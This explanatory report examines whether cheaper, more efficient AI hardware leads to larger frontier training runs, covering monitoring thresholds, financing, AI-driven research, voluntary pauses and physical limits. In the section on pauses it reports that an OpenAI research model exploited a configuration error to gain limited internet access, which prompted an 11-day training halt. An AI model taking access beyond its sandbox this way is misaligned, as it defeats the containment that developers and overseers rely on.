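Universities and small companies would face restrictions immediately. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit. Their owner might have to move them to a monitored data center and use them remotely, as many cloud customers already do. For a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and give officials access to its training data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The developer could use only approved methods, so a university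 laboratory could not try a new training method at that scale.

These costs would be hard to justify if a model's danger depends mostly on how capable it is relative to other models, and if defenses work. They may be acceptable to someone who thinks one dangerous model in the wrong hands could kill millions of people. Under either view, monitoring ever smaller clusters costs more every year, which is why Barnett recommends acting while most AI computing power is still in a few large data centers.

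### Chips that are not GPUs

New hardware could initially be easier to monitor than GPUs. A handful of companies and laboratories would probably make superconducting or photonic computers in small numbers, so a government could ask each for a list of customers. Barnett thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon make AI chips without enormous factories, because new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature.

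Compute governance would become harder later, if production spread. Governments can track GPUs because their makers all depend on the same few suppliers. Hardware that didn't need ASML's most advanced machines or TSMC's factories would avoid some of these control points, but perhaps not all, since a photonic processor would still need conventional memory.

Existing definitions may also leave such hardware out. MIRI's draft is broader than most rules need to be. It covers GPUs, Google's TPUs, other AI accelerators, and chips designed for other purposes that work well for AI, but only if they are made with a 28-nanometer process or a finer one. A photonic or superconducting chip with larger features would be excluded, however fast it was. The exclusion looks like a drafting mistake, because Scher and colleagues write in their notes that any sufficiently powerful set of chips usable for AI should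 be monitored.

The unit of measurement is a harder problem. The draft measures computing capacity in 16-bit FLOP/s, which suits digital chips. Regulators would have to decide how many FLOP to count for each random sample before they could apply the draft to thermodynamic hardware.

Limits in megawatts would become outdated even faster. Snowcap Compute claims a 25-fold efficiency gain for its superconducting chips. If a whole facility improved by that much over the H100 sites in the table, 10 MW would be enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. Nobody has built such a facility, but a developer that did could train a model at the scale of the 2025 frontier, even without better algorithms, at a site that satellites might barely detect.

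## What could stop cheaper compute from leading to larger frontier runs?

A developer's power capacity equals what it has spent on data centers divided by the cost per watt. Spending has grown quickly throughout the era of frontier training while the cost per watt has hardly changed, so the sites have grown. This growth could end if developers no longer want larger runs, can't pay for them, or face legal limits, or if new hardware suddenly costs much more per watt. Some of these changes would shrink the sites, while others would shrink only the largest training runs.

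### Flattening returns and a shortage of text

A larger run usually needs more text as well as more compute. If a developer increases parameters and text in proportion, both grow with the square root of training compute, so a run with a thousand times the compute needs about 32 times as much text. For a model like Apertus, the training text would rise from 15 trillion tokens to about 470 trillion. Wiesner and colleagues write that language models have already been trained on most high-quality text, after which further scaling brought diminishing returns and developers turned towards smaller models. If ordinary text were the only training material, developers would struggle to use a thousandfold gain in hardware efficiency for pretraining.

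Demand could also flatten while models are still improving, if nearly everyone already has a model good enough for routine tasks. Epoch AI described this kind of saturated market after DeepSeek's release.

Capabilities had not flattened by late 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits that in some cases improved on published ones by a factor of ten or more. Both claims come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and neither shows how much of the progress came from larger pretraining runs rather than better methods or more reinforcement learning.

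Wiesner and colleagues think reinforcement learning removes the data limit, because a model can produce its own attempts at a task and learn from the scores. They expect developers to reinvest even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency. The argument is strongest in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and weaker for tasks that nobody can score reliably. It also doesn't show that customers will pay enough for each improvement to cover its cost, even if models keep getting better with more compute.

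The clearest sign that compute use is flattening would be a developer training its next flagship model with no more compute than the last, despite having spare chips and money. Its spending on experiments and reinforcement learning would also have to level off, since otherwise it may only have moved the compute there.

### When spending outgrows cash flow

For most of the AI boom, the large cloud companies could pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. At those rates, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

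The five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations generated, according to Murugaboopathy (2026), *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*. This had not happened in any earlier year since the data began in 2011. They made up part of the difference by cutting share buybacks by 83%, and Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

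Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied (early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta). One-off costs explain some of this. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, notes that a $5.2 billion EU fine and a growing stock of its own AI chips also reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Investors were still unhappy. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day fall since the company went public, and that Meta's shares fell too.

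If spending and cash flow are both about $730 billion in 2026 and keep growing at the rates Epoch AI measured, the companies will need about $340 billion from other sources in 2027 and about $1 trillion in 2028. The rating agency S&P expects a less extreme path, with six large companies having negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recovering by 2029.

Larger frontier runs may also depend on whether lenders will finance them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic obtained chips and buildings worth far more than it could have bought itself. Anthropic agreed to lease more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems for five years. A company set up for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips, and repays the debt from Anthropic's lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money by selling the chips. Broadcom,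 which profits from TPU sales, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. A similar arrangement, with Google's support, raised another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers.

Investors agreed to much of this when Anthropic's revenue was still about $9 billion a year. They even lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, though at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Because of these deals, Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's share sale in November also supports this view. It raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), enough for nearly 2 GW of data centers at Epoch AI's typical price.

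Epoch AI's two findings are compatible. Large companies have started to need outside money, and in early 2026 it was available. But the case study covers about $50 billion of debt, a small fraction of what the trends would require by 2028, and most of that debt depends on guarantees from companies that also earn money from AI. If demand for AI fell, the guarantors would be less able to cover the debt just as the borrowers stopped paying.

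Executives at smaller companies are more worried about capital. After a panel with Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck. These companies have weaker credit than Google or Microsoft, so a shortage of money would affect them first.

A shortage of money would probably stop the footprint from growing before it made it smaller. With a constant budget and cost per watt, a developer can replace its old chips and keep using the same amount of power. Even a crash would leave most existing sites running, because electricity is only about 7% of their yearly cost and the owners have already paid for the rest. A new owner might buy a bankrupt company's cluster cheaply and use it for a large run.

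Early signs of a funding shortage would include much higher interest rates on debt that no supplier guarantees, and companies cutting their spending plans because they can't raise money. Microsoft's cut in October doesn't count, because Fitzgerald attributes it to late deliveries from outside suppliers.

### More compute for customers and experiments

A company's largest training run can stop growing while the company keeps filling large data centers, because the same chips can often train a flagship model, run experiments or serve customers. The company will use them where they earn the most.

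Within weeks, serving a model to customers can take as much computation as training it did. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so serving it matches the training computation after about 44 trillion tokens. At a hypothetical trillion tokens a day, that takes about six weeks. Models that reason at length use more tokens per answer, so they reach that point sooner.

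The available figures are consistent with a shift away from the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's disclosed power capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At 40% utilization, that many H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, twelve times the training compute of Grok 4. Yet Grok 4, which xAI trained in 2025, is still the largest known run. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept growing fourfold a year, someone should by now have completed a run several times as large. Either developers are using much of their new compute for other purposes, or they now disclose too little for outsiders to notice the larger runs.

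However, the largest run can keep growing even if its share of the compute falls. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so the largest run would stay the same size only if its share of that capacity fell by 70% every year. A run that started with 25% of a site would have about 2% after two years. Companies could accept that decline for a while, but their sales depend on having a good model, and a larger training run can improve every answer the model later gives.

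In this case, the rebound argument would hold for the size of sites but not for the size of training runs. Inspectors would see growing campuses that mostly serve customers, and they could infer even less from a site's size about what its owner was training. An owner could still do a very large run by switching many of the chips back to training, if those chips had fast enough connections.

To show whether this is happening, a company would have to publish its total compute and how much of it went to its largest run, to experiments and to customers. If the total kept growing while the largest run did not, the company would be shifting compute to other uses rather than losing interest in it.

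### A thousandfold gain within a few years

Chips could also become more energy-efficient so quickly that developers can't afford enough of them to use all the power available at their sites. Suppose chips become a thousand times as energy-efficient but still cost the same per unit of speed. Ignoring savings on electricity and buildings, a budget that used to buy enough chips to draw 1 GW now buys enough to draw 1 MW. If the budget then doubles every year, power use takes log₂(1,000), or about ten, years to return to 1 GW.

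The length of the gap depends on how much cheaper the hardware also becomes:

| Gain in computation per joule | Gain in computation per dollar | Power on the original budget | Years to return to 1 GW if the budget doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | None | 1 MW | 10 |
| 1,000× | 10× | 10 MW | 6.6 |
| 1,000× | 100× | 100 MW | 3.3 |
| 1,000× | 1,000× | 1 GW | 0 |
| 25× | None | 40 MW | 4.6 |

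The last row uses the efficiency gain that Snowcap Compute claims for its superconducting chips. No company has sold hardware with a gain like those in the other rows, so only arithmetic supports this case.

Falling prices are the main reason to expect less than ten years. The first machines built with new hardware are usually expensive, but they get cheaper as production grows and competitors appear. Budgets might also grow faster, because very cheap computation could make new uses profitable, as better steam engines did. If the budget tripled every year, even the first row would take only 6.3 years. A developer that normally gives a tenth of its compute to its largest run could also give that run all of it, which would replace another 3.3 years of budget growth.

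The gain might also arrive gradually. If efficiency rose fourfold a year for five years while budgets doubled each year, the site would shrink to about 31 MW and then start growing again. It would still take ten years in total to return to 1 GW, but at its smallest the site would be over thirty times as large as in the first row.

There are also reasons to expect a longer gap. Doubling a budget every year for ten years multiplies it by about a thousand. If the budget started at $7 billion, the value of the hardware in Colossus, one system would end up costing more than a fifth of US GDP. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster expansion of compute production would require dramatic economic changes. Without lower prices, the largest site might never return to its old size.

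The supply of new chips could grow more slowly than demand. If chip makers could only double their output of the new hardware each year, more spending would mostly raise its price. But developers would keep running their existing GPUs in the meantime, so the total footprint would fall much less than that of a site built only with new chips.

An independent test that reported the price and total power draw of a complete training system would show whether such a gap is likely. If the system used far less energy per FLOP than a GPU system but cost about as much, developers might soon give up reserved grid connections.

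### Research done by AI

Algorithms might improve so quickly that a modest cluster could train a frontier model. This could happen if AI systems took over most of the research on training methods, since the copies of a model that a company can run far outnumber the people it can hire.

How much those researchers would speed up progress depends heavily on how much compute their experiments need. In a simple model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of the compute for experiments. A hundred times as many researchers would then make research ten times as fast with no additional compute. If better algorithms normally cut training compute threefold a year, one year would bring ten years of progress. That is a 59,000-fold reduction, so a run like Grok 4's would need about 3 kW instead of 170 MW. But if every new idea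 needs its own experiment and the existing researchers already use all the compute, a hundred times as many researchers would achieve almost nothing extra.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* supports the faster outcome. It concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations in its catalog. Capable AI researchers might also choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable past improvements worked much better at large scale, so researchers with small clusters could easily overlook the next such improvement.

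In Anthropic's quantum circuit work, Claude Mythos 5 proposed a design, received a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the question, because a computer can score such a circuit without a training run. Testing whether a new training method works for a frontier model may require a large run, which takes weeks or months on expensive chips.

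Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei, who acknowledges that AI can't yet build its own successor but thinks it may be able to soon. He wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait.

Frontier sites might stay large even if algorithms improve very quickly. The AI systems doing the research need chips, and a company with a large cluster could use the new methods in a much larger run. Modest clusters would be enough for the frontier only if that larger run brought little benefit, or if the company kept the methods secret and had no rival to outdo. Otherwise, the new methods would mainly make older capabilities much easier to reach in small facilities.

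The strongest evidence that cheaper compute had stopped leading to larger frontier runs would be a company training its best model with far less compute than its previous best, even as its fleet of chips grew. It would also be good evidence if a small company reached the frontier without learning from a larger company's models.

### Pauses, waiting periods and legal limits

Developers might have the money and the desire for larger runs but hold back because of safety concerns or the law. This became more than a theoretical possibility in September 2026, when the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

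OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

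On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The delay was still in force in early December. According to UA.News, smaller research runs are continuing, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

These pauses are short relative to how fast frontier training compute grows. If it grows fourfold a year, a six-week delay puts a developer about 15% behind the trend, and an 11-day delay about 4%. A developer that waits can also start with more chips or newer ones, so a delay may not make the eventual run any smaller.

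Tech Trenches, a software developer's newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see pretraining start. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

Voluntary restraint is also hard to maintain among competitors. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

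The effect of a law on the footprint would depend on what it limited:

| Limit | Effect of more efficient chips | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Less power for the same run | Better model, same power |
| Model capability | Less power for the permitted model | Less power for the permitted model |
| Site power | Larger run on the same power | Better model, same power |
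| Waiting time between models | Larger runs still possible | Better models still possible |

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. An agency would block the training or use of models above a threshold unless safety had improved enough to match. While the block lasted, every efficiency gain could reduce the footprint of the permitted models. But developers would expect the agency to lift the block eventually, so they might keep building large sites. The agency would also have to predict a model's capabilities before training, when training compute is one of the few measures available.

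Wiesner and colleagues propose caps or taxes on the resources AI uses. A cap on energy would limit energy use however large the rebound, if governments could enforce it. An electricity tax would have to be very high to have much effect, because doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of a data center by only about 7% in Epoch AI's model.

A US law might have some effect abroad even without an international treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That effect would shrink if Chinese developers relied less on American work, and a country outside any agreement could keep using its efficiency gains for larger runs.

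No measure in force at Anthropic or OpenAI sets a maximum size for a training run. A binding threshold would be a real change, as would a developer with enough chips for a larger run publicly verifying that it had not started one.

### If efficiency stops improving

All of these cases assume that hardware keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency stalls, each increase in training compute needs a proportional increase in energy. Wiesner and colleagues expect something like a stall because they think chips and cooling are approaching physical limits.

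The best-known physical limit is Landauer's bound, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A chip erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to 0 without keeping a record of whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the disorder, or entropy, of the cell. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much entropy to appear elsewhere, and the chip releases it as heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is:

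energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 at its peak 16-bit speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. Its distance from the bound depends on how many bits a circuit erases in one operation, which varies with its design:

| Bits erased per FLOP | Minimum energy per FLOP | Room for improvement over an H100 |
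|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 250 million-fold |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 15 million-fold |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 250,000-fold |

Even in the last row, improvement could continue at 1.4-fold a year for about 37 years. Reversible circuits could in principle go beyond the bound because they avoid erasing information.

Landauer's bound is therefore no reason to expect a stall soon, but ordinary transistors will reach practical limits much earlier, because a switch needs far more than the minimum energy to work reliably and moving data along wires also uses energy. Progress has been slower since about 2000. If only a further hundredfold improvement were possible, transistors would reach that limit in about 14 years at the current rate.

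If efficiency gains stalled, the footprint could grow much faster. A 100 MW training run would grow to about 6 GW after five years if training compute, efficiency and duration followed their historical trends. Without any efficiency gains, the same training compute would need about 32 GW. Building 32 GW of capacity would cost about $1.4 trillion at today's prices per gigawatt, compared with about $260 billion for 6 GW.

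Few developers could pay for that, so a stall might slow the growth of training compute instead. If chips also stopped getting cheaper and budgets doubled every year, the 100 MW run would grow to only about 3.2 GW in five years. The footprint would grow fastest if chips kept getting cheaper while their energy use per operation stayed the same, because each dollar would buy chips that draw more power in total. Two or three generations of chips with lower prices but little gain in FLOP per joule, measured in the same number format, would be a warning sign.
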